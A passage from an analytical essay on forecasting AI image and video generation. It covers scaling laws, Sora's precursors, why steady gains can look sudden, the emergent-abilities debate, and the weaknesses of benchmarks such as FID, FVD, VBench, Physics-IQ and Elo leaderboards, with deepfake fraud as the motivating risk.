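A forecast of loss is useful only if it also indicates what viewers will think of the output, and two developers have reported that it does. Esser, Kulal and colleagues (2024) described the research behind Stable Diffusion 3 in *Scaling Rectified Flow Transformers for High-Resolution Image Synthesis*. They trained one architecture at increasing sizes, up to 8 billion parameters, and found that lower validation loss "correlates strongly" with better automatic scores and human ratings. *Movie Gen* (2024), Meta's report on its video model, compares copies of the model saved at different points in training. The later copies had lower loss and did better with human judges, and Meta's team concluded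 that loss could be a useful proxy for human evaluation during development.

A correlation between loss and human ratings within a single training run is decent evidence that loss can tell a developer whether the run is going well, but weaker evidence that it can be used to compare different models. Almost everything about a model improves together during a run, so loss would correlate with ratings even if it missed much of what viewers care about. A harder test would check whether viewers equally like two differently built models with the same loss.

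Esser and colleagues give a reason to expect that such a test would fail. Before the scaling study, they compared 61 ways of setting up the training and did not rely on loss to pick the best because, they explain, the losses of different approaches are "incomparable" and don't necessarily track the quality of the output. *Do Generative Priors Align with Human Naturalness Perception?* (2026) explains that the raw numbers mean different things because models differ in how they calculate loss and in the compressed form of the image they work on. Its researchers get round this by altering a picture, measuring how much one model's loss changes, and comparing that change with how much less natural people find the altered version. Even if OpenAI and Google published their losses, the two numbers could not be used to tell whose videos look more real.

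Researchers also disagree about how much to rely on loss when comparing models within a family. Ge and colleagues regard it as the right measure of the main training stage because it doesn't depend on how someone later generates or refines the output. Chickering and colleagues point out that a model with low loss may still make poor pictures, and they also measured several automatic quality scores. These scores improved predictably with compute too, but the best ratio of training data to model size depended on the score. A developer would train on about 150 image tokens per parameter to get the best score for matching the prompt, but nearly 300 to do best on another common score. Two models trained with the same compute could therefore rank differently depending on the score.

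In the driving study, loss fell between 1.1 billion and 9 billion parameters, and three of four automatic quality scores improved. The fourth, one of two video scores, worsened from 33.9 to 37.2 (lower is better), then recovered after further training. A single score could be a quirk, and no human judges were involved, but a forecaster who predicted that score from the loss would have got the direction wrong.

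### What outsiders could have known before Sora

*Scalable Diffusion Models with Transformers* (Peebles and Xie, 2022), the clearest public precursor of Sora, appeared fourteen months before it. Most image diffusion models then used a convolutional network. Peebles and Xie used a transformer instead and called the design a diffusion transformer. They trained twelve versions, which differed in size and in how finely they divided up the image. Processing an image once took between 0.3 billion and 118.6 billion operations, depending on the version.

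Peebles and Xie judged the output by FID, which measures how far the statistics of generated images are from those of real ones. FID improved steadily as the number of operations per pass went up. Versions that used similar amounts of computation had similar scores even when their parameter counts differed, so computation seemed to matter more than parameter count. After longer training, the largest version reached an FID of 2.27 on a standard test. The best earlier diffusion model had scored 3.60, and the best earlier model of any kind had scored 2.30.

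Training was also stable at every size, without the sudden failures that can ruin a large run. Smaller models could not catch up by using more computation on each image. One version used five times as much per image as a larger version and still scored worse. This suggested that the developers who could pay for the most training would reach the best quality first.

By the paper's method of counting, the best model took roughly 6 × 10²⁰ operations to train, about a thousandth of the estimate for MAGI-2. There was clearly a lot of room to use more computing power, and Peebles and Xie ended by urging others to try larger models and to use the design to generate images from text.

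But the paper doesn't cover video. Its models generated single images from a fixed list of categories, such as dog breeds, and took no written prompts. Building Sora also required compressing video in time as well as space, cutting it into patches that a transformer could process, and finding good captions for an enormous number of clips. OpenAI's *Video generation models as world simulators* (2024), the technical report on Sora, cites public work for much of this. Researchers had already described how to run diffusion on compressed images, train on images in their original shapes, and improve a training set by having a model rewrite its captions. In December 2023, two months before Sora, Agrim Gupta and colleagues published *Photorealistic Video Generation with Diffusion Models*, which the report also cites.

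A well-read outsider at the end of 2023 could have forecast that if a rich laboratory trained a large diffusion transformer on video, the result would be much better than anything then available. It was harder to tell whether a laboratory was doing this, because no paper revealed that OpenAI was spending the money, how much it was spending or when it would finish. One clue was that Peebles and Tim Brooks, who is thanked in the 2022 paper, were both working at OpenAI, where they became the first two authors listed on the Sora report. Someone who knew they were there would have had good reason to raise the probability that OpenAI was training such a model, but not to predict the month it would finish.

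OpenAI then confirmed the general idea in its Sora report, writing that quality "improves markedly" with training compute. The report shows the same scene, made from the same prompt and starting noise, with a base level of compute, four times as much and 32 times as much. OpenAI attributed some unexpected abilities, such as keeping track of an object that passes out of view, purely to scale. *Under The Hood*, an analysis of Sora by the investment firm Factorial Funds, reproduces the three versions of the scene as evidence that video models improve with compute as language models do.

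The comparison provides little data for a forecast. OpenAI chose the examples and did not give the base level of compute, the size of the model or any losses, so a reader could see the direction of the change in quality but could not fit a curve to it. If Sora had followed the driving study's law for compute, whose exponent is 0.154, then 32 times the compute would have left about 59% of the loss that training can remove. A moderate fall in loss can apparently make a striking difference on the screen, which is one reason steady progress may look sudden.

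People found Sora easy to explain after OpenAI demonstrated it. *Sora What*, a reaction posted on LessWrong, attributed it mostly to OpenAI having "pressed the scaling button super hard". That was a reasonable reading of OpenAI's report, but before the demonstration, forecasters would also have had to guess the budget and the date.

### What the formulas leave out

A scaling law holds only while the developer keeps the same training recipe and the same kind of data. Most of what made recent video models more useful, or more dangerous, came from changes other than adding computing power or data.

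- New data can add abilities that hardly affect the average loss. OpenAI found that detailed captions made Sora follow prompts better, and that training on videos in their original proportions improved the framing. More of the same footage may do little: when Besnier and colleagues cut their stock from 5,500 hours to 55 but trained for just as long, loss rose only from 0.0939 to 0.0980.
- Post-training, the further training that follows the main run, can matter more than size. In the driving study, the 1.1-billion-parameter model with post-training beat the plain 9-billion-parameter model on three of four quality scores. (Some of the gain probably came from the extra information it received about the car's path.)
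- These laws cover silent pictures, so a forecaster who had perfectly predicted the loss of a silent model would have had no warning of the speech in Veo 3.
- Editing tools and reference material, such as the photographs that make impersonation easier, let users do new things with a model that is no better on average. The Sora report shows the model animating still images and changing the setting of an existing video.
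- Better designs shift the whole curve. Chimera reached the same training loss as a comparable version of Wan 2.1, an existing video model, with 7.3 times less compute.

Chimera also shows that an ability can appear outside the range of a model's training. The team trained it only on five-second clips, but it could make 30-second videos in which frame quality, measured by FID, was only 6.5% worse towards the end. Ge and colleagues attribute this to the model's design, and neither of their fitted laws includes clip length.

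Undisclosed budgets are the largest obstacle for outsiders. Sand.ai published MAGI-2's parameter and token counts, so anyone can roughly estimate its training compute, but OpenAI deliberately left such details out of its Sora report. Errors from guessing these details can easily exceed those of the curve itself. If an outsider guesses a tenth of the true budget and doesn't know about a design improvement as large as Chimera's, their estimate of effective compute will be too low by a factor of 73. With the driving study's exponent, the part of the loss that training can remove would then be about half of what the outsider predicted. The developer's engineers, who know the budget and the design, could make a much better prediction before the run begins.

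## Why steady improvement can look sudden

An engineer can predict a model's loss to within a few per cent and still be surprised by its pictures. Much of the surprise comes from three effects that can make steady progress look like a jump. A scene looks wrong if any part of it looks wrong, viewers overlook flaws below a certain size, and the public sees only the models that developers release. Forecasters need different measurements to anticipate each effect.

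### When every part has to be right

Suppose a user wants a clip of a politician giving a speech, and five things have to be right: the face, the voice, the lips, the hands and the lettering on the podium. The model gets each one right with probability p, independently of the others, so the whole clip is right with probability p⁵. If the user makes ten clips and keeps the best, the chance that at least one is right is 1 − (1 − p⁵)¹⁰.

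| Each part right | All five right in one clip | At least one good clip in ten |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 3% | 27% |
| 80% | 33% | 98% |
| 95% | 77% | Over 99.9% |

Early progress is easy to miss. Suppose a clip succeeds only if all five of its parts are right, and each part is right or wrong independently. When accuracy per part rises from 20% to 50%, whole-clip success rises from 0.03% to 3%, and a tester who tries twenty prompts at that point still has a 53% chance of seeing no success. A later rise in accuracy per part from 80% to 95% adds more than 40 percentage points to whole-clip success.

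The jump comes earlier when users can make several attempts and keep the best one. If a model gets each part of a clip right 80% of the time, a single clip usually fails, but a batch of ten almost always contains a good one. The blogger Scott Alexander allowed for this in a 2022 bet on image models by counting a prompt as solved if any of ten pictures got every detail right.

When a model generates several images from one prompt, somebody still has to pick out the good one. Yu, Xu and colleagues (2022) asked Google's image model Parti for ten red apples and used a second program to rank the results (*Scaling Autoregressive Models for Content-Rich Text-to-Image Generation*). Only one of the top eight pictures showed ten apples, and the program had ranked it second.

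Real mistakes are rarely independent. *UniEvo-VL* (2026) describes GenEval 2, a test for image models with 800 prompts that each combine three to ten requirements, such as an object, its colour or its position. *EPIC* (2026) reports that the image model FLUX.2-Klein-9B met 79% of single requirements but got only 34% of whole prompts right. If its mistakes were independent, it would have got about 25% of whole prompts right, so the failures must cluster in some of the pictures. A forecaster who multiplied the success rates for single requirements would have predicted too low a score.

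*EPIC* then added a program that checks each requirement and either rewrites the prompt and tries again or edits the picture. With this program, the model met 90% of single requirements and got 71% of whole prompts right. Whole-prompt success doubled without anyone retraining the image model, so a tool built after release can cause this kind of jump. To predict such a jump, a forecaster would have to know the accuracy of each part, how often failures coincide, and how many times users can retry.

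### Experiments on image models

In *Compositional Abilities Emerge Multiplicatively*, Okawa, Lubana and colleagues (2023) studied the effect in a small diffusion model that drew large or small circles and triangles in red or blue. They trained it on four of the eight combinations, asked for the others, and used automatic classifiers to judge shape, colour and size. A small blue triangle was the hardest request because it differed from every training combination in at least two properties. By the fourth pass through the data, the model drew roughly the right shape and size but kept colouring it red. Around the fortieth pass, it quite suddenly began to draw small blue triangles.

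When Okawa and colleagues multiplied the three classifier scores, they saw a sharp rise. When they added the scores instead, the same pictures seemed to show smooth progress. They called the first pattern multiplicative emergence and explained it with a simple formula. Suppose that at each training step a model has a probability p of learning each of n skills, and that it never forgets one. After t steps, it has all n skills with probability

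P = (1 − (1 − p)ᵗ)ⁿ.

With p at 5%, the model has a 40% chance of having a particular skill after 10 steps, but only a 1% chance of having all five skills in a given set. After 60 steps, the chances are 95% and 79%. The model needs 14 steps for an even chance of having one skill, 40 steps for five, 53 for ten and 66 for twenty. If real models behaved like this, they would be able to generate scenes with ten or twenty parts fairly soon after scenes with five.

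The formula treats all skills as equally hard, but in the experiment colour held the model back until late in training. Some of the suddenness therefore came from the model's slowness in learning colour. Okawa and colleagues found a partly similar pattern in photographs of celebrities' faces, but they warn against applying their results directly to large models.

A model can also have an ability before ordinary prompts bring it out. Park, Okawa and colleagues (2024), in *Emergence of Hidden Capabilities*, trained a similar model five times and asked for small blue circles, a combination missing from the training data. With ordinary prompts, some runs succeeded after about 8,000 training steps and others never did. When they exaggerated the colour in the prompt, or adjusted the model's internal representation of it, all five runs succeeded from about 6,000 steps. Neither the loss nor the ordinary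 accuracy curve showed when the model gained the ability.

These were toy models, but the wording of a prompt makes a large difference in commercial ones too. *Video models are zero-shot learners and reasoners* (Wiedemer, Li and colleagues, 2025) tested Google's Veo 3 on tasks such as completing a symmetrical pattern. The best prompt beat the worst by 40 percentage points on one set of patterns and 64 on another. If users discover a better prompt months after release, the model will seem to have improved suddenly. A tester looking for hidden abilities therefore has to try many prompts and, if they have access to the weights, adjust the model's internals.

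Parti is an older example of uneven progress across model sizes. Yu and colleagues trained four versions on the same data:

| Parameters | FID (lower is better) |
|---|---|
| 350 million | 14.10 |
| 750 million | 10.71 |
| 3 billion | 8.10 |
| 20 billion | 7.23 |

The last increase in model size brought the smallest improvement in FID, but only the largest version put a correctly spelled "Welcome Friends!" on a kangaroo's sign. Spelling the phrase correctly requires getting all fourteen letters right. A model that got each letter right 90% of the time would succeed in 23% of attempts, and one that got each right 98% of the time would succeed in 75%. Human raters preferred the largest version to the next largest for realism in only 57% of comparisons, but someone who needed a readable sign would have noticed a much bigger difference.

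*Emerging Properties in Unified Multimodal Pretraining* (2025) describes how BAGEL, a model that makes and edits images, gained abilities at different times within one training run of about 5 trillion tokens. It reached 85% of its best score for making images after 0.68 trillion tokens, for simple edits after 2.64 trillion, and for edits that require reasoning after 3.61 trillion. Its score for the hardest edits rose from 15 to 45 late in training. The loss curves gave no clear sign of this rise, but the developers could see it because they tested saved copies of the model on the edits themselves. They had also raised the resolution and the share of mixed text-and-image sequences for the later part of the run, which may explain some of the rise.

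### The last visible flaw

Viewers judge a clip by the flaws they notice, not by its average error. Suppose a fake face flickers at the edges, and the typical viewer notices flicker above a strength of 3 on some scale. Viewers' thresholds follow a bell curve around that figure, with a standard deviation of 0.5. Reducing the flicker from 10 to 4 lowers the share of viewers who notice it from 100% to 98%, and reducing it further to 2 lowers the share to 2%. The second improvement is a third as large as the first, but it makes the fake convincing.

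If viewers differed more, the change would be more gradual. With a standard deviation of 2, reducing flicker from 4 to 2 would lower the share who notice from 69% to 31%.

In *Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?*, Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo (2023) deliberately produced a jump of this kind. They trained simple networks of increasing size to compress and rebuild small photographs, and the average error fell smoothly as the networks grew. They then counted only the photographs whose error was below a fixed cutoff, and this new score rose sharply at a certain size. A cutoff is therefore enough to create a jump, but they chose this cutoff themselves, and they knew of no studies on whether human judgement has such a threshold.

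The order in which models learn may determine which flaw disappears last. *How Compositional Generalization and Creativity Improve as Diffusion Models are Trained* (2025) reports that diffusion models first produce images that are coherent over small areas, and only later over larger ones. If video models behave similarly, they would learn to generate convincing skin before they could generate a body whose limbs fit together properly.

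How small a flaw must be to go unnoticed also depends on how people watch, since compression and small screens hide flaws. To predict when fake clips will start to pass as real, a forecaster would need to track the size of particular flaws and measure what share of viewers notice them at each size, in the viewing conditions where the abuse would occur. An overall detection score isn't enough because it doesn't show which flaw gave a clip away.

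### Progress between releases

A developer can test saved copies of a model throughout training, but the public sees only a few finished products. Wiedemer and colleagues compared Veo 2 and Veo 3 on small mazes, in which the model had to animate a red circle moving to the exit without crossing a wall. Veo 3 solved 78% of the mazes within ten tries and Veo 2 solved 14%. If the tries were independent and the mazes equally hard, Veo 3 would succeed on about 14% of single tries and Veo 2 on about 1.5%, so Veo 3 would usually fail with one try but usually succeed within ten.

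Google announced the two models five months apart, in December 2024 and May 2025. Wiedemer and colleagues count from the releases in April and July 2025, which were only three months apart, so progress looked faster to people who waited for the products. Nobody outside Google could tell from two results whether the ability had grown gradually or appeared all at once.

Parti had no public release at all, so people who judged progress by the models they could use themselves missed its legible writing.

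To predict this kind of jump, a forecaster would need dated test results from unreleased models. Outsiders seldom have those, but they can run the same prompts on every release and plot the results against both release date and estimated training compute. MAGI-2's improvement over its preview version looks sudden when plotted by date, but Sand.ai had increased compute about fourteenfold, so the improvement may fall on an ordinary curve when plotted against compute.

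### The dispute over emergent abilities

Researchers have argued about sudden improvement mostly in language models. *Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models* (Wei, Tay and colleagues, 2022) defines an ability as emergent if larger models have it and smaller ones don't, so nobody could predict it by extrapolating from the smaller ones. For example, versions of the language model GPT-3 scored close to zero on short arithmetic problems until the score jumped at 13 billion parameters.

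Schaeffer and colleagues replied that many of these jumps came from the scoring. An exact-match score gives no credit for a sum with one wrong digit. When they counted wrong digits in the same GPT-3 answers instead, performance improved smoothly with size. With more test questions, even the small models beat chance on the exact-match score. The researchers could query only four sizes of GPT-3, with none between 6.7 billion and 175 billion parameters, and a gap that wide can make gradual improvement look sudden.

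"Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?" found that more than 92% of the abilities labelled emergent in BIG-Bench, a large collection of tests for language models, appeared under two scoring rules. One was exact match, and the other was a multiple-choice mark that gives full credit if the model ranks the right option first and none otherwise.

Wei and colleagues had already conceded that exact-match scoring can hide gradual gains, and found that loss on six tasks improved while the scores were still near chance. They thought this explanation was incomplete, partly because jumps also occurred on classification tasks, which don't require long answers. Schaeffer and colleagues reasonably replied that the mark on a multiple-choice question also changes all at once, when the right option becomes the most probable. When they rescored the language model LaMDA with the Brier score,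 which uses the probability the model gives to the right answer, its jumps on those tasks disappeared.

Changing how a task is scored doesn't remove every jump. *Mechanism and Emergence of Stacked Attention Heads in Multi-Layer Transformers* (2024) describes a retrieval task that a transformer can't solve with fewer than a certain number of layers. Chance also affects whether a jump appears. *Random Scaling of Emergent Capabilities* (2025) reports that small models of the same size, trained from different random starting points, split into a group that did well on an addition task and a group that did poorly. A researcher who trains one model of each size may therefore see either a smooth curve or a jump. *Emergent Capabilities Arise Randomly from Learning Sparse Attention Patterns* (2026) reports that the training step at which an ability appears is also random, even though loss falls smoothly.

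To predict jumps like these, a forecaster would need many repeated training runs, and even then could give only a probability that the next model will have the ability. Few developers could afford to train a leading video model repeatedly, so the evidence will probably keep coming from small models. *Agentic Large Language Models*, published in October 2026, still describes the suddenness of emergent abilities as contested.

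Some of the disagreement is about what "emergent" means. *Large Language Models and Emergence* (2025) points out that researchers also call an ability emergent when nobody explicitly trained the model for it. Wiedemer and colleagues use the word this way for many of Veo 3's skills. A video model's ability to solve a maze without maze training is surprising, but it may have developed gradually.

### Why the jump can be real for a fraudster

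A smoother metric makes a jump easier to predict, but the jump is just as useful to a criminal. A partly correct clip doesn't help a fraudster if the victim hangs up because the lips don't match the voice. With the five-part clip, a fraudster would need 32 attempts on average to get a usable result at 50% accuracy per part, but only 1.3 at 95%. If each attempt took five minutes to make and check, separate clips for a hundred victims would take about 267 hours at 50% accuracy and 11 hours at 95%. Accuracy per part would less than double, but the time one person needs would fall from more than six working weeks to two working days.

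The number of tries also differs between kinds of fraud. A fraudster who sends a recorded clip can discard failed attempts, so if each part succeeds 80% of the time, ten tries are nearly always enough to get a usable clip. A live video call allows only one try, which would succeed 33% of the time. Recorded impersonation should therefore become reliable earlier than live impersonation, even if both use the same model.

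Converting a smooth forecast into a forecast of usefulness also magnifies its errors. An engineer who predicts that next year's accuracy per part will be between 80% and 95% has made a fairly precise forecast, but for the live call that range means a success rate anywhere from 33% to 77%.

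## What image and video benchmarks measure, and what they miss

Forecasters need measurements of how often today's models get a face or a voice right before they can predict how often next year's will. Most public measurements come from benchmarks, which combine a fixed set of prompts or clips with a rule for scoring a model's output. The popular ones measure resemblance to real footage, agreement with the prompt, believable physics or general appeal. Nobody designed them to measure whether output deceives people, so a forecaster has to work out how closely each score relates to that.

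### Fréchet distances

Fréchet Inception Distance, or FID, compares a large set of generated images with a large set of real ones, usually 50,000 of each. A researcher runs both sets through Inception-v3, an older object-recognition network, which turns every image into 2,048 numbers called features. The researcher then works out the average of each feature, how much it varies, and which features vary together. The distance between the two sets is

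FID = ‖μr − μg‖² + Tr(Σr + Σg − 2(Σr^½ Σg Σr^½)^½)

where r stands for real and g for generated, μ is the list of averages and Σ is the table of variances and covariances. The first term is the squared distance between the average real image and the average generated one. The second compares how the two sets spread around their averages (Tr means adding up the diagonal of the table). With only one feature, the formula shrinks to (μr − μg)² + (σr − σg)², where σ is the standard deviation. If the real images average 5 with a standard deviation of 2, and the generated ones average 6 with a standard deviation of 1, the distance is 1 + 1 = 2. Because of the second term, a model that keeps making the same typical picture gets a poor score.

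Fréchet Inception Distance (FID) compares a set of generated images with a set of real ones, and lower scores are better. Because it scores the set as a whole, it doesn't measure what share of a model's images would pass as real. It is also a poor guide to which model's images look most realistic. *HYPE* (2019) compared FID with people's judgements of realism and found a rank correlation of −0.029, where −1 would have been perfect agreement. *Exposing flaws of generative model evaluation metrics* (2023) tested 41 models in a much larger experiment with over 1,000 paid participants. People found the images from diffusion models the most realistic, yet those models ranked worse on FID. A forecaster who relied on FID in 2023 would therefore have underrated diffusion models, the family that includes Sora.

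FID can get worse even when the images improve. In *What Does Fréchet Distance Measure?*, Lee and Kim (2026) increased the number of denoising steps in Stable Diffusion 1.5 from 15 to 50. The images improved according to ImageReward, a program that scores pictures one at a time, but FID got worse. Two-thirds of the increase in FID came from the pictures becoming simpler, often with a single subject, while the real photographs in the comparison set were cluttered. *Rethinking FID Through the Geometry of the Reference Dataset* (2026) also attributes part of the problem to the choice of real images, since a more varied set can make FID worsen as the samples get better.

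Fréchet Video Distance, or FVD, uses the same formula as Fréchet Inception Distance, but with features from I3D, an action-recognition network for video. Ge, Mahapatra and colleagues tested how much FVD depends on motion in *On the Content Bias in Fréchet Video Distance* (2024). They warped every frame of a set of real clips in the same way, which gave an FVD of 317.10. Then they warped each frame differently and slightly less, which made the clips wobble badly. Most people would prefer the steady clips, but the wobbling ones got the better (lower) score, 310.52.

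They repeated the comparison on six video collections, keeping the quality of individual frames equal. Flicker raised FVD by 14% to 36% on five of them, but by only 3.6% on FaceForensics, a collection of face videos. FVD was therefore least sensitive to flicker on the videos most like deepfakes, where flicker is one of the signs of a fake.

Ge and colleagues also froze generated clips by repeating the first frame sixteen times. They cut FVD by between 32% and 55% by choosing the most favourable 2,048 of 16,384 frozen clips. For one model trained on time-lapse footage of skies, the chosen frozen clips scored 116, better than the 157 for its ordinary moving clips. They attribute this to the I3D features that FVD uses. A network can recognise "playing saxophone" from the saxophone alone, so I3D's training did not require it to learn much about movement. With features from VideoMAE-v2, a newer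 network that learned from unlabelled video, the same method lowered the score by only 5% to 13%.

### VBench and VBench-2.0

*VBench* (2023) objects to summing up a video model in one number, because people want different things from a video, and divides quality into 16 dimensions. A tester generates clips from 946 prompts, and a separate program scores each dimension. One program checks whether the subject keeps its appearance from frame to frame, another measures how smoothly things move, and an object detector looks for whatever the prompt asked for. Seven of the dimensions form a quality score and nine form a semantic score, which reflects how well the clips match their prompts. *NOVA* (2026) gives the formula for the total:

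Total = (4 × quality + semantic) / 5

A model that scores 85 for quality and 75 for semantics (how well it follows prompts) gets a total of 83. If its semantics score rose by five points, its total would rise by one.

VBench's quality score, which carries four-fifths of the total weight, can miss serious faults. *DisCa* (2026) compares two ways of speeding up a video model. One produced an obviously malformed example and the other a clean one, but the two methods' quality scores differed by only 0.9%. Low resolution may be part of the reason. *WorldJen* (Inbasekar, Rom and Shlomovits, 2026) points out that several of VBench's programs shrink each frame to 224 by 224 pixels, which averages away small flaws. These may be the last visible flaws that decide whether a viewer believes a clip.

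A full VBench run also requires 6,230 clips, which discourages outsiders from testing expensive hosted models. The public leaderboard lists results that users upload as well as 68 models that VBench's team has certified, according to *Position* (2026). Anyone forecasting a VBench score should say which kind of entry counts.

*VBench-2.0* (Zheng, Huang and colleagues, 2025) moves beyond superficial faithfulness, such as sharp frames and a basic match to the prompt, to the harder test of intrinsic faithfulness, such as correct anatomy, physics and common sense. It has 18 dimensions in five categories and relies heavily on a vision-language model that answers yes-or-no questions about each clip. Inbasekar and colleagues complain that such a judge tends to answer "yes" unless the failure is catastrophic, which pushes every model's score towards the top.

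Their alternative asks the judge for marks from 1 to 5 on ten questions per dimension. When they replaced Google's Gemini 3 Flash with Anthropic's Claude Sonnet as a judge, the six video models stayed in the same order, but their marks fell by about a point. Veo 3.1 Fast averaged 4.28 with Gemini and 3.25 with Claude. A forecast that "a video model will average 4 out of 5" would therefore already have come true under Gemini's marking while remaining far from true under Claude's.

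### Physics tests

Motamed, Culp and colleagues (2025), in *Do generative video models understand physical principles?*, built Physics-IQ from real experiments, such as a row of dominoes with a rubber duck in the middle. They ran each of 66 experiments twice and filmed them from three angles. A model receives the start of a clip or a single frame, usually with a written description, and must generate the next five seconds. A program compares the result with the real footage.

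Three of its four measures concern movement: where it happens, where and when, and where and how much. Each is an overlap divided by a total. If things move in 100 pixels of the real clip and 80 pixels of the generated one, and 60 of those pixels are the same, then movement covers 120 pixels in all and the overlap score is 60/120, or 0.5. The fourth measure is the average squared difference between pixels, and a larger difference lowers the model's score. The researchers scale the combined score so that two real recordings of the same experiment would score 100.

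In January 2025 the best model, Google's VideoPoet, scored 29.5, and Sora came last of eight with 10.0. But Sora's videos were the most realistic on the researchers' other test, in which Gemini 1.5 Pro had to pick the generated clip out of a pair. It identified Sora's clips 55.6% of the time, barely better than guessing, and other models' clips up to 86.9% of the time. Sora scored low partly because it often cut to a new shot when the prompt asked for a fixed camera.

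In *VideoPhy-2*, Bansal, Peng and colleagues (2025) used human judges instead of reference footage. Their prompts covered 197 actions, from juggling to pole vaulting. Three people rated each clip from 1 to 5 for how well it matched the prompt and, separately, for how well it obeyed everyday physics. A clip passed if it averaged about 4 or better on both. The best model, the open-weight Wan2.1-14B, passed 32.6% of the time, and 21.9% on a harder subset. Sora passed 23.3% of the time, but the researchers had to generate its clips manually and tested only 60, so its true rate could be from about 13% to 34%.

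Motamed and colleagues found no significant correlation between realism and physical accuracy across eight models (r = −0.46, p = 0.25), but with so few models, the result is compatible with anything from a strong negative relationship to a modest positive one. Bansal and colleagues had many more data points because they compared individual clips. Their physics ratings had a correlation of just 0.09 with an automatic score for visual appeal and 0.002 with the amount of motion. Visual appeal isn't quite realism, but this evidence doesn't support using either realism or physical accuracy to predict the other.

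A poor physics score offers little reassurance about impersonation. A model can fail most of a benchmark's physics experiments, such as those with falling dominoes, and still produce a convincing speech by a politician, because the speech needs only a face, a voice and some small gestures.

The scores also depend on details of the test. Rädsch, Asano and colleagues (2026) audited Physics-IQ in *Physics-IQ Verified* and found unclear prompts for 69 of its 198 test clips. In 59 of the clips, something irrelevant to the experiment, such as a rotating platform, affected the score. Fixing these problems considerably changed the ranking of six recent models (a rank correlation of 0.46 with the old order), and Wan 2.2 dropped from first to third.

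In their tests, Sora 2 scored 42.8 on the original prompts in October 2025, 13.5 in December and 12.7 in April 2026. The October figure comes from a single run, but repeated runs of the same model usually differed by only a point or two. With better prompts, the April score rose to 25.3. This is a problem for forecasters because a hosted model's score can evidently change a great deal while its name stays the same, so each score needs to be reported with its date and the exact prompts.

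### Preference leaderboards

Artificial Analysis, whose blind votes between pairs of clips also produced the rankings of MAGI-2 and H3, publishes Elo ratings. On the usual scale, the chance that model A's clip beats model B's is

P(A beats B) = 1 / (1 + 10^((RB − RA)/400))

where RA and RB are the ratings. Shykula, Yermakov and colleagues (2026), in *DF26*, a study of fake public-speaking videos, list the ratings of seven video models in August 2026. Grok Imagine 1.0 had the highest, 1,221, and HunyuanVideo 1.5 the lowest, 1,016. The gap is 205 points, so the exponent is −205/400, or about −0.51, and 10 to that power is 0.31. Grok Imagine should therefore win 1/1.31 of its comparisons with HunyuanVideo, or about 76%.

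The formula uses only the gap between two ratings. Adding 500 points to every model would leave all the predictions unchanged, so 1,221 has no meaning apart from the other ratings on the list. A 205-point gap could separate two crude models or two models that fool everybody. The ratings don't measure how close any model has come to genuine footage, because the comparisons don't include any. Even if Artificial Analysis added real clips, voters would still be choosing the clip they liked better, and they might well prefer a glossy fake to a dull recording of a real press conference. Finding out when video becomes deceptive requires asking viewers whether it is real.

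The votes also seem to depend more on how well a clip follows the prompt than on how realistic its people look. Inbasekar and colleagues collected 2,696 votes on six video models and weighted each quality by how much it helped predict which clip won. Matching the prompt received the largest weight, 0.26 out of 1. The realism of human figures received zero, meaning it added nothing beyond what the other qualities captured. The weights are rough, since they predicted only 62.6% of a separate set of votes, but they suggest that a model could climb a leaderboard by following instructions better without making its faces any more believable.

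HunyuanVideo 1.5 and a version of Grok Imagine scored nearly the same on the corrected Physics-IQ (33.4 and 34.8), although voters strongly preferred Grok's clips. This comparison is rough because the physics test started from an image, while the votes concerned video made from text.

Ratings from different months are hard to compare. Runway (2025) announced that Gen-4.5 ranked first on Artificial Analysis's text-to-video leaderboard, with 1,247 points as of 30 November 2025. Grok Imagine 1.0 came out two months later and had 1,221 points in August 2026. The higher score doesn't mean Gen-4.5 makes better video, because new models and votes were added between the two dates, and the scores may come from different versions of the leaderboard.

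A model's rating can fall even if the model doesn't change. Some rating systems, including the one in *WorldJen*, keep the average at 1,500. Suppose three models have 1,600, 1,500 and 1,400 points, and a fourth is added that is rated 200 points above the best of them. To bring the average back to 1,500, every rating has to drop by 75 points, so the old leader falls to 1,525 with the same clips. Comparing two models' ratings from the same list on the same day is the safe way to measure progress.

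### Which tests can still separate models

Several scores are so close to their maximum that a much better model could hardly raise them. *SynthForensics* (2026) tested eight recent generators on both versions of VBench, and the first three rows here come from its results.

| Measure | Scores | Room left to separate models |
|---|---|---|
| VBench's extra dimensions for image-to-video | 0.97 to 0.99 out of 1 | Almost none |
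| VBench-2.0, identity and clothes | Nearly perfect | Almost none |
| VBench-2.0, human anatomy | 0.86 to 0.96 out of 1 | Some |
| Physics-IQ, corrected version, June 2026 | 25 to 35 out of 100 | Plenty |
| VideoPhy-2, March 2025 | 32.6% for the best model | Plenty at that date |
| Artificial Analysis Elo, August 2026 | 1,016 to 1,221 for seven models | Always some, because ratings are relative |

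Saturation is an old problem in this field. *The AI Index 2021 Annual Report* (2021) noted that by 2018 generated faces were so good that people had difficulty seeing further progress.

AI models used to judge realism can also overrate generated video. *VideoASMR-Bench* (Wang, Wu et al., 2025) tested whether AI models could spot fake versions of ASMR videos, which are close-up recordings of soothing sounds such as tapping and cutting. The models identified only 12.54% of Veo 3.1's fakes, although people still did much better. A forecaster who relied on the models would have announced too early that AI video had become convincing.

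### What an extrapolation would have predicted

Suppose that at the end of 2023, a few weeks before Sora, someone had tried to forecast the next year of video from benchmark scores. VBench was one month old, and neither Physics-IQ nor VideoPhy-2 existed. That left FVD, which dates from 2018. Ge and colleagues later ran four models from this period through the same procedure, so their scores are comparable:

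| Model | Year | FVD, human actions (UCF-101) | FVD, time-lapse skies |
|---|---|---|---|
| DIGAN | 2022 | 562 | 157 |
| TATS | 2022 | 330 | 126 |
| StyleGAN-V | 2022 | Not in the comparison | 57 |
| PVDM | 2023 | 349 | 60 |

On both collections, the 2023 model scored slightly worse than the best 2022 model. A forecaster using these scores would have concluded that progress had stalled, or at best predicted slightly better sixteen-frame clips, which last about a second. Nothing in the table would have led them to expect Sora's scenes of up to a minute. Four models are weak evidence of a trend, and including others might have changed it. But all four were small research models trained on narrow collections of video, so even a perfect forecast of their successors would have been little help in predicting what a well-funded lab could do with far more computing power.

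Image scores would have been no more help. The diffusion transformer, Sora's clearest public forerunner, beat the previous record FID by only about 1%, so the forecaster would have had no reason to single it out from a list of record scores.

The situation was only slightly better before Veo 3's release in May 2025. Physics-IQ had been public for four months and VideoPhy-2 for two. Each had published a first round of scores, which showed how well models performed but not how quickly they were improving. VBench had been running for eighteen months, long enough to show a trend, but its scores can't exceed 100%, so any upward trend must flatten as models approach that limit. A comparison of benchmarks by Wang and colleagues reports that neither VBench nor the original VideoPhy uses audio, so like the scaling laws, they gave no warning of Veo 3's speech.

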